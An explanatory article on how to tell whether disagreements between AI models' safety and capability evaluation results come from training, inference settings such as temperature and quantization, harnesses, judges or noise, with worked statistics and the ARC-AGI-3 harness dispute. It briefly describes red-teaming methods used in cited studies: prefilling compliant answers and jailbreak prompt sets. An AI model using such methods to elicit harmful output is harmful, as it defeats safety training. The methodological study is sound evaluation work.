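# Attributing disagreement between AI models' evaluation results to training or inference settings

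## What a safety evaluation result depends on

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model produces output that its developer or tester considers harmful or otherwise unacceptable. In one common design, an evaluator sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and counts how many it complies with rather than refuses. Other designs measure social bias, refusal of harmless requests, or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

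Developers, researchers and government institutes use the resulting rates to compare models, and two models often get different rates on the same evaluation. The difference may come from training, the way the evaluator ran the models, the labels on the responses, or chance. A setting is any choice about how to train, run or score a model. To attribute a difference is to say which setting or settings caused it.

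In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator sends the same 100 harmful requests to two models, once each. Model A complies with 12 and model B with 30, so B looks less safe. Less careful training could explain the difference, but so could many choices made after training.

### From training data to a reported rate

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate which piece of text (a token) is likely to come next. Developers set the weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the pretraining stage as feeding the model massive amounts of data to produce a base model. A base model continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through some mix of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses), preference optimization (training toward responses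 that raters prefer to the alternatives) and reinforcement learning (rewarding responses that score well on some measure).

A training recipe consists of the data, the training stages and numerical choices such as the size of each weight update. A training run carries out a recipe once and ends with one set of weights. Each run uses a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. The seed is not part of the recipe, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with different weights. Developers also save copies of the weights during a run, called checkpoints.

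Few developers publish all of this. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception. It documents an open family of models that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, trained on another 100 billion, and then trained on 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, to handle longer text. Because the checkpoints are public, outsiders can follow a safety score through the stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) did this for the smaller Olmo 3 model on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch that produces an ordinary assistant, supervised fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.0%, preference optimization raised it, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. In the branch that produces a model that reasons at length before answering, the rate was 8.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 7.6% at the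 end. The two branches also differ in their data and training objectives, so the gap between the finished models does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

Inference settings are the choices made when someone runs a model's weights to produce responses. The best known is temperature, which controls how often the model departs from the most probable next token. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable one. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate text the model generates before its answer. Numerical precision is the number of digits the computer keeps in its arithmetic, which operators often reduce to save memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that outputs vary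 even at temperature zero because of how providers batch requests, and that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

Even a modest study has many such settings. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts. Larsen recorded the versions of three pieces of software, the type of processor, a batch size of 32, four temperatures, five seeds, the absence of a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and a limit of 512 tokens per response. Because of that limit, an answer that would have become harmful only after the 512th token could pass as harmless.

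Many deployed models also run inside a scaffold, software that splits tasks, calls tools such as a search engine, and passes text between model calls. A scaffold can change the model's input. Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that one type, which breaks a question into parts for separate model calls and merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points across six models and four benchmarks.

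The evaluator then needs test items, the individual requests or questions. Sets of harmful prompts are mostly small, typically 100 to 500 items, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). A judge must also decide whether each response is a refusal. The judge may be a person, a purpose-built classifier, or another language model that follows written grading instructions.

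Judges disagree with one another, and the size of the disagreement depends on which model they are judging. Larsen had two language models label the same 35,005 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. They gave the same label 89.1% of the time, but one labeled 87% of the responses as refusals and the other 80%. If a judge were equally strict with every model, its results would still show the gap between models. But Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found that the difference between them varied by up to 24 points depending on which model had written the responses.

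The reported rate also depends on how evaluators count partial answers. In Larsen's data, Google's Gemma 3 12B fully complied with about 7% of requests and partially with another 14%, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B fully complied with about 1% and partially with 6.5%. The gap between the two models is 6 points if partial answers count as safe and 14 points if they count as unsafe.

### What could explain the gap between A and B

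Any link in this chain could explain the 18-point gap between model A and model B. B's developer may have used a training recipe with fewer examples of refusal, or the recipe may have been as good as A's but happened to produce worse weights. The evaluator may have used different inference settings, such as a higher temperature for B than for A. A scaffold may have split B's requests into pieces that looked harmless individually. The judge may have misread B's style, for instance by counting a polite opening as compliance when nothing useful followed. Finally, the gap may be due to sampling noise, in which case another 100 requests, or a second response to each of the same requests, might have closed it.

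Several of these explanations can be true together, and outsiders usually cannot see most of the relevant settings of a commercial model. Noise is the easiest explanation to check because it takes no new experiment. If noise is enough to explain the disagreement, there is no remaining difference to attribute to training or inference settings.

### Testing for noise

The usual approach treats the 100 requests as a random draw from a much larger population of similar requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. If a model complies with a share *p* of *n* independent requests, the standard error of that share, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole population, is

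$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

For model A this gives 3.2 percentage points and for model B 4.6. The standard error of the gap combines them:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

The observed gap of 18 points is 3.2 times its standard error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 29 points. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap this wide would appear in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 such comparisons, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the gap is still quite uncertain, and an attribution that accounts for 10 points would fit these data about as well as one that accounts for 25.

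The calculation can be more precise because both models answered the same requests. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models on each request and computing the standard error of those differences. The standard error then depends on how many failures the models share. If B complied with all 12 of the requests that A complied with, plus 18 more, the standard error of the gap falls to 3.9 points. If the models had no failures in common, it would rise to 6.3, and the 18-point gap would still be nearly three standard errors. When an evaluator compares more than two models, the widest gap among the many pairs will often be large by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore starts from a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests all the models at once and reduces to the paired comparison when there are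 only two.

Repeated responses to the same request should not be counted as separate requests when calculating the standard error. Suppose the models had scored 12% and 17% on 100 requests. That gap of 5 points is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. If the evaluator collects ten responses to every request, enters 1,000 responses per model into the same formula, and finds the same rates, the standard error drops to 1.6 points and the gap appears to be more than three standard errors wide. This inference is wrong because there are still only 100 requests. If both models give the same response every time, the extra 900 responses per model contain no new information.

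Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to one question. Data noise comes from having drawn these questions and not others. With *K* responses to each of *n* questions, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

$$\frac{\text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}/K}{n}$$

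so more responses shrink only the second term. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, going from one response to two cuts the total variance by a third and going to four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats are still worth having. Wang found, mostly on tests of coding and mathematics, that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models answer the same questions. The right procedure is to average the responses to each request first and then treat the 100 averages as 100 observations.

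The same problem arises when test items resemble one another. Twenty requests, each written in five wordings, are closer to 20 independent observations than to 100. Miller's correction adds a term for the correlation within each group of similar items, and it tripled the standard error on one reading test.

None of these formulas accounts for error from the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, included the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions when re-estimating the error, and found that conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in applications to safety and ideology. If that held for models A and B, the 5.6-point uncertainty would grow to between 12 and 19 points, and the gap would no longer be clearly distinguishable from noise. This probably overstates the problem for a comparison,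 because judging errors that raise both rates equally cancel out of the gap. However, Beyer and colleagues found errors particular to one model, which do not cancel.

### Level, pattern and ranking

The 18-point difference is a disagreement in level, meaning how often the models fail. Models can also disagree in pattern, meaning which items they fail on. Suppose models C and D each comply with 12 of the 100 requests, the same number as A.

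| Pair | Both comply | Only A complies | Only the other model complies | Neither complies | Same outcome | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10 | 2 | 2 | 86 | 96 | 0.81 |
| A and D | 2 | 10 | 10 | 78 | 80 | 0.05 |

All three models have a compliance rate of 12%. C fails on almost the same requests as A, while D fails mostly on different ones. The number of matching outcomes hides much of this difference, because A and D still match on 80 of 100 requests. Two models that each refuse 88% of requests would match on about 79 of them by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of image classifiers, makes the same point with two observers who are each right 95% of the time. If they answer independently, they agree on 90.5% of items.

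Cohen's kappa (κ) is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 0 means the failures overlap as much as chance would produce, and 1 means they are identical. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied kappa to the errors of image classifiers and people under the name error consistency. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that kappa cannot be high when two failure rates are far apart. With 12 failures for model A and 30 for model B, its maximum is 0.48, even if B fails on every request that A fails on. Above temperature zero, model A may not comply with the same 12 requests on a second run, so its agreement with another model should be compared with its agreement with itself across two runs.

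In real data, models can differ widely in which prompts they fail on. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models responded to 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of them, but all seven did so on only 18. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did. The failures still overlap more than they would by chance, since seven models failing independently at the same average rate, 3.7%, would have produced at least one failure on about 1,400 prompts. How often models fail and which prompts they fail on can also have different causes. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the amount of sycophancy varied with the training data, while post-training determined which items elicited it.

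Two evaluations disagree in ranking when they put the same models in a different order of safety. The models' rates can change a lot without affecting the ranking if they move together, but a shift of a point or two can reverse the order of two models that were close. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored one fixed set of responses from six models with 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their places under nearly every wording, and the reversals occurred among the other four. *SafetyRepro* (2026) varied the evaluation harness, the software that presents the items and scores the responses, for three open models on XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Changing the harness alone was enough to produce all six possible orderings. A gap as wide as the one between A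 and B should remain after a rewording that moves each rate by a few points. It might not remain after a change of judge, if the new judge treated the two models as differently as the judges that Beyer and colleagues compared.

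## What it means to attribute a gap to a setting

Suppose noise cannot explain the 18-point gap between models A and B, and the evaluator notices that A ran at temperature 0 and B at temperature 1. The difference in temperature could explain part of the gap, and the difference in the models' weights could explain the rest. To say how much of the gap is due to each, the evaluator needs a definition of attribution.

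Under the counterfactual definition used here, the part of a gap that a setting accounts for is how much the gap would change if that setting took another value and every other setting stayed the same. To apply it, the evaluator has to run the combinations missing from the published comparison, which are A at temperature 1 and B at temperature 0. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Effect of temperature |
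|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 16% | +4 points |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Gap (B minus A) | 8 points | 14 points | |

Under this definition, the share of a gap attributed to temperature can depend on which model's temperature the evaluator changes. The published gap between A's 12% and B's 30% is 18 points. If the evaluator raised A's temperature to match B's, the gap would shrink to 14 points, so temperature would account for 4. If the evaluator instead lowered B's temperature to match A's, the gap would shrink to 8 points, so temperature would account for 10.

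### Why the order matters

The same two answers appear when the evaluator turns A's result into B's one step at a time, and the parts add up to the 18-point gap whichever change comes first. Changing the temperature first raises the rate from 12% to 16%, and changing the weights then raises it to 30%, so 4 points are assigned to temperature and 14 to the weights. Changing the weights first raises the rate to 20%, and changing the temperature then raises it to 30%, so 8 points are assigned to the weights and 10 to temperature.

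The orders disagree because temperature has a larger effect on B than on A. The size of the disagreement is the interaction between the two settings:

$$(30 - 20) - (16 - 12) = 6 \text{ points}$$

Economists face the same problem when they split a change in inequality between two causes. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that a step-by-step decomposition assigns the whole interaction to one of the two factors. In the example, it would assign the 6-point interaction to whichever setting changes second. If the interaction were zero, both orders would give the same answer.

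Nothing about the models makes one order better than the other, because A and B differ in weights and temperature at the same time, and nobody produced B's result by changing A in steps. Sometimes the changes do happen in sequence, as when a company replaces the model in its product in March and raises the temperature in April. The company can then use the real order to work out how much each change added when it happened, but not what the temperature change would have done to the old model.

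A common way to avoid choosing is to average over all the orders. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses it to explain why a lender accepted one applicant and declined another, and gives the formula for two factors. Applied to A and B, it gives

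$$\text{temperature} = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 10) = 7, \qquad \text{weights} = \tfrac{1}{2}(14 + 8) = 11$$

This is the same as giving each setting its effect on A at temperature 0 (4 points for temperature, 8 for the weights) plus half of the interaction.

The rule extends to any number of settings. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which is about banks' stress-test forecasts, shows that the parts add up exactly to the total gap in every order, and therefore also in the average. But the number of rates to measure grows quickly, from four for two settings with two values each to 1,024 for ten such settings. With ten settings, there are also more than 3.6 million orders to average over.

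Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and it discards information. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) objects that a researcher may want to distinguish between situations that the Shapley value treats alike. Suppose that raising the temperature had lowered A's rate from 12% to 2% and increased B's from 6% to 30%. B would be safer than A at temperature 0 and much less safe at temperature 1, but the published gap would still be 18 points and the Shapley shares would still be 7 and 11. Evaluators who publish the shares should therefore publish the four rates too.

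The shares are also less certain than the gap. If each of the four rates comes from 100 requests and their errors are independent, the interaction of 6 points has a standard error of 7.8 points, so it cannot be distinguished from zero. Temperature's share of 7 points would have a standard error of 3.9. Using the same requests in all four runs usually reduces these errors, for the reason Miller gives for paired comparisons, but dividing a gap among settings generally takes more requests than detecting it.

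### Causes, shares of variance and shares of a gap

The statement that temperature "explains" a result can mean different things. It can mean that temperature causes a difference, for example that raising it from 0 to 1 makes model B comply with 10 more requests in every 100. This can be true even if no one has published a comparison in which temperature differs. The statement can also mean that temperature accounts for part of a particular gap, such as 7 of the 18 points between models A and B.

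A setting can affect the size of a gap even when it is the same for both models. If the evaluator had run both models at temperature 1, the published gap would have been 14 points, and none of it would have come from a difference in temperature. But the higher temperature would still have made both models comply more often than at temperature 0, and it would have widened the gap by 6 points.

The remaining claim is about a share of variance, meaning the fraction of the spread among all the results in a study that a setting accounts for. The four rates in the table have a mean of 19.5%, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 179. The weights account for 121 of this total, temperature for 49 and the interaction for 9. Temperature's share of the variance is therefore 27%, while its Shapley share of the published gap is 7/18, or 39%.

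The share of variance attributed to a setting depends on how widely the study varied it. Suppose each model's compliance rises linearly with temperature. Temperature would account for 12% of the variance in a study that used temperatures 0 and 0.5, 46% in a study that used 0 and 2, and none in a study that ran everything at 0. Each model's response to a one-unit increase in temperature is the same in all three studies.

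The choice of models matters as much. If a third model that complies with 60% of requests at temperature 0 and 67% at temperature 1 is added to the original four rates, the average effect of temperature is still 7 points, but its share of the variance falls from 27% to under 3% because the models now differ much more from one another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how far scaffolds and test items affect the ranking of AI agents, and it recommends redoing such an analysis when the set of competing models changes. Temperature can therefore explain 3% of the variance in safety scores and still explain most of the gap between two particular models.

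A setting can receive a share of variance without having any effect. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) describes this problem for Shapley shares, where a variable that has no effect on the outcome still gets a positive share if it is correlated with a variable that does. For example, if the developers who train their models most carefully also tend to recommend low temperatures, some of the effect of careful training will be attributed to temperature in a survey of released models at their recommended settings.

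### Confounding

Two settings are confounded when they change together, so that the data cannot tell their effects apart. Counting makes the problem plain. Suppose A and B differ in ten settings, including the training data, the temperature and the scaffold. Even if there are no interactions, the published comparison says only that

$$e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_{10} = 18$$

where each *e* is the effect of one setting. This is one equation with ten unknowns. The effects could be 1.8 points each, or one could be 18 and the rest zero, or one could be 40 with others pulling the opposite way.

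Sending more requests makes the 18 on the right-hand side more precise but does not add another equation. To estimate ten separate effects, the evaluator needs at least eleven configurations, such as the original A and ten versions of it, each with a different setting changed. Eleven are enough only if the settings do not interact. If any combination of settings might interact, the evaluator needs all 1,024 configurations.

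The same difficulty can arise with only two settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3% on a public set of puzzle games with the benchmark's official software and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI had turned on two features. One keeps the model's private reasoning after each move instead of discarding it. The other, called compaction, summarizes the earlier part of a long game instead of deleting it. OpenAI describes improvements from each, but the 25-point gain is for both together, so either feature could account for almost all of it. OpenAI also changed the limit on the text available to the model from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. It considered this a minor difference because most of the text consists of game grids, in which one character is usually one token.

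Evaluators can reduce the number of unknowns by giving both models the same settings wherever possible, such as the same temperature, scaffold and judge. The models' weights still differ, and they combine the effects of every choice in training, as in the two branches of Olmo 3.

### Holding settings fixed: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

All of this assumes that an evaluator can give two models the same setting. That seems easy with temperature, which is a number. It is harder when the setting is a piece of software, because software that works well with one model may work badly with another.

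ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark in OpenAI's experiment, tests capability, not safety. A model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the official tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results the same day for two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. They differ in how much of its earlier moves and reasoning the model can still access. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features a developer has built for its own models. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction.

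ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort on tasks that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

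Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter. The weights were the same, so the gap of 37.2 points comes from how ARC Prize ran the model. But the scores also come from different reasoning efforts, max on the Standard harness and high on the adapter. If the harness is changed first, it accounts for 35.9 points and effort for 1.3. If effort is changed first, it accounts for −7.9 points and the harness for 45.1. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is 40.5 points for the harness and −3.3 for effort. The value for effort is negative because on the Standard harness the model does worse at high effort than at max. ARC Prize takes each score from a single run, so a difference as small as 1.3 points may be noise, but the effect of the harness is large in either order.

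The table also shows how much a study's conclusions can depend on a setting it never varies. Reasoning effort moved Astra's score by as much as 45 points on the Standard harness but by about 3 on the adapter, partly because a model that already scores 97% has little room to improve. A researcher who used only the adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Changing the model first, then the harness and effort, attributes 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap to the model and 37.2 to the harness and effort. Checking the reverse order would require Sol's score with the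 adapter on the same tasks. OpenAI's 38.3% cannot be used because it comes from the public tasks.

### Identical settings or each model's best

ARC Prize argues that a common harness gives a consistent comparison across developers and keeps human ingenuity out of the score. A harness written for a particular test can contain much of the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test involving Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on a known game environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A common harness also stops developers from trying many configurations and publishing the best result. TNW reports that Hardy and Anka Reuel, who worked together on *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, call this practice "benchmaxxing".

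OpenAI replied that a common harness can still favor some models. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act, with their earlier reasoning still available, and its products run them that way. The official software discarded this reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again from its past actions and brief notes. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation fits ARC Prize's later results for Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted part of the criticism. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, but allowed general-purpose features available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different features, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

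An evaluator who runs both models with identical settings compares their weights under those particular conditions, while one who uses each model's own settings compares two complete systems as their developers intended them to be used. For A and B, the first comparison gives a gap of 8 points at temperature 0 and 14 points at temperature 1. If the developers deploy A at temperature 0 and B at temperature 1, the second comparison gives the published gap of 18 points. In that case, the published gap is a fair comparison of the products but a poor measure of the difference in training, because the temperatures also differ.

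Hardy and colleagues make the same distinction. If a model happens to work well with its scaffold, that is a real advantage when choosing a system to deploy, but an error when ranking the models themselves. In their data from nine benchmarks of AI agents, evaluations ranked complete systems much more reliably than they ranked the underlying models. They also note that a condition cancels out of a comparison only when all the models share it and it affects them equally. All the models shared the Standard harness, but OpenAI complained that it did not affect them equally.

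Nobody knows when the search for a model's "best" settings is over, so a ranking by best settings partly reflects how much work people have put into each model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official test in July 2026, and OpenAI presented Sol's 38.3% as beating it, although the official score came from a different set of tasks. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later claimed that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's own harness. If this vendor's account of its own product is right, the 30.2% was far below what the same weights could do.

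In a safety evaluation, the "best" settings could also mean opposite things. For a developer's reputation, they are the settings under which the model complies with the fewest harmful requests. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could obtain needs the settings under which the model complies with the most. A customer needs results from the settings used in the product. An evaluator who lets each developer choose the settings has to specify which of these purposes they should serve.

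Some settings cannot be made the same for every model. Astra's adapter preserves reasoning in a form that ARC Prize cannot read and that OpenAI's own service handles, so an evaluator cannot run another company's model with it. The evaluator can instead hold a rule fixed, such as "use the context management that the developer provides to all its customers". Two models then run with different software, and a gap between their results can be attributed only to the weights and software together. A crossed design cannot separate the two effects, because the necessary combinations of weights and software do not exist.

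## Sampling, numerical precision and reasoning effort

Attribution is easiest for settings that an evaluator can change without retraining the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run a model at two temperatures, or with and without intermediate reasoning, while its training stays the same. If the evaluator runs every model under every value of the setting (a crossed design), they can measure the setting's effect on each model separately.

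### How temperature and seed determine a response

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, with the temperature controlling the odds. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

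A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. Suppose a harmful request leaves two plausible first tokens, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure", and "I" scores 2 points higher. The chance of "Sure" is 12% at temperature 1, 1.8% at temperature 0.5 and 0.1% at temperature 0.3. Temperature 0 involves no random choice and is called greedy decoding. Above zero, the seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used to pick tokens, so the same scores and the same seed give the same text.

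Raising the temperature makes less probable responses more common. The model usually complies more often with requests it would most likely refuse, and refuses more often when it would most likely answer. Over hundreds of requests these changes partly cancel, so the average refusal rate can stay nearly the same while many individual outcomes change.

Larsen ran each of the 876 harmful prompts on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), which gave 20 responses per prompt from each model. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts received more than one of Larsen's three labels across the 20 responses. Counting partial compliance as refusal cut the average share from 24.9% to 11.4%, because some prompts had varied only between those two labels.

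Larsen measured stability as the share of a prompt's responses that received that prompt's most common label. When only the seed varied, average stability was 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1. The difference is small because most prompts got the same label every time, but the share of prompts whose label changed at least once in five seeds rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. The increase was larger for Llama 3.1 8B (5.1% to 23.6%) than for Gemma 3 12B (4.9% to 12.6%).

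Larsen also calculated that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matches the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. With the temperature fixed and the majority taken over five seeds, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the single response is one of those that determine the majority. A 7.5% error rate in individual labels changes the model's overall rate by less than 7.5 points, because some errors make the model look safer and others less safe.

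More consistent responses are also not always safer on average. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1, where responses were least consistent. Larsen cautions that the model may have produced more incoherent text at that temperature, which would not make it safer in any useful sense. Consistency and safety also did not match across models. Gemma was the most consistent but refused least often, while Qwen3 8B refused most often but changed its label on 27.7% of prompts.

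### When temperature affects models differently

In some tests, changing the temperature changes the average result a lot, and in different directions for different models. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) tested six models on a request for financial advice that would break insider-trading laws. Between temperatures 0 and 0.7, the violation rates of the DeepSeek and Qwen models rose about tenfold, from roughly 3–5% to 30–50%. Mistral's model had a high rate at temperature 0, which fell as the temperature rose. The Claude and GPT models stayed near zero throughout.

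The effect of temperature here depends strongly on the model. An evaluator who tested only at temperature 0 would have found DeepSeek close to Claude, rather than far from it as at 0.7. The result comes from one scenario and a small organization, the Aithos Foundation. Changes on different prompts could cancel out in a large benchmark, so a tenfold rise in one scenario does not imply a tenfold rise there.

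*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found a weaker interaction between temperature and base model. It compared temperatures 0 and 0.7, averaging over five seeds. The higher temperature always made models built on Llama more harmful, but had no discernible effect on models built on Mistral.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical results

Greedy decoding is deterministic in principle, but it can produce different texts from the same prompt in practice. At temperature 0, Larsen got five identical texts for only 73.4% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B.

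The variation starts because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's token scores come from very long sums. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that these tiny differences usually leave the highest-scoring token in first place, but can swap two tokens that are almost tied, after which the rest of the text can diverge.

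*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes changes in the order of the sum between runs to batching, an explanation that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change how the software groups its additions. The same request sent twice may be processed in batches of different sizes. Rounding alone does not explain the changes in order, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor in the 2025 paper, gave exactly the same result every time. A fixed seed does not stop batching from changing the scores, because it controls only the random choice of tokens.

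Software can remove this dependence, but it then runs somewhat slower. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts with standard software and one after the company made the order of additions independent of the batch. An evaluator with full control of the machine may not have the problem. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, generated 100 responses twice from each of two models on a single Apple computer, and each response was identical both times.

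The judge's labels can also vary. Larsen's judge, running at temperature 1, gave different labels to five identical texts from Qwen 2.5 on 9 of 154 prompts. At least 9 of that model's 81 apparent changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge.

### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. It needs no further training, so an evaluator can compare the rounded model with its original. In the simplest method, the software divides the range of a small group of weights, such as 64, into equal steps. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the 4-bit values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. With eight bits it becomes about 0.229.

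In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied precision and temperature together. They tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1, covering 161 of the 162 combinations. Six judge models labeled about 322,000 responses.

Reducing precision to 4 bits left the rate of successful attacks unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at full precision, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mainly affected consistency, as in Larsen's data. Decision instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1 among the vulnerable models, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. The interaction index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Negative values mean that lower precision and higher temperature together did less damage than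 the sum of their separate effects, so the two generally did not worsen each other's effects.

However, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of bit width, because Prasad and Pal used GPTQ for the 8-bit models and AWQ for the 4-bit models. Both methods use sample text to choose the rounded values, but in different ways. A finding that 4-bit models are usually safe could therefore reflect the use of AWQ rather than the bit width. Separating the two effects would require 4-bit GPTQ models, 8-bit AWQ models, or preferably both.

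Kaya compared several methods at about the same number of bits. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and counted how often the model then produced harmful content. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya used 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around safety training, and let the model begin its own answer. The table gives the change in compliance from the 16-bit original, in percentage points.

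| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, simple rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, simple rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

For both models, the changes at 8 bits and with Q4_K_M (a format popular for running models on personal computers) are not distinguishable from zero, and neither is the change with AWQ for Llama. The other changes are statistically significant. Simple rounding to 4 bits made Llama comply less and the other model comply more, and AWQ reproduced only the increase. Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

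Kaya used controls to test whether any change to the weights of this size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors within each group, or replacing them with random noise of the same overall size, changed compliance by an average of only +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama. Reversing the sign of every error gave estimates in the opposite direction (−3.0 and +3.7), although neither was significant by itself. Halving the errors in Llama reduced the drop from 10.3 to 5.8 points, and doubling them increased it to 17.8. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors and not just their size. The label "4-bit" is too vague to identify the setting behind a gap, and audits of different 4-bit versions of the same model can disagree.

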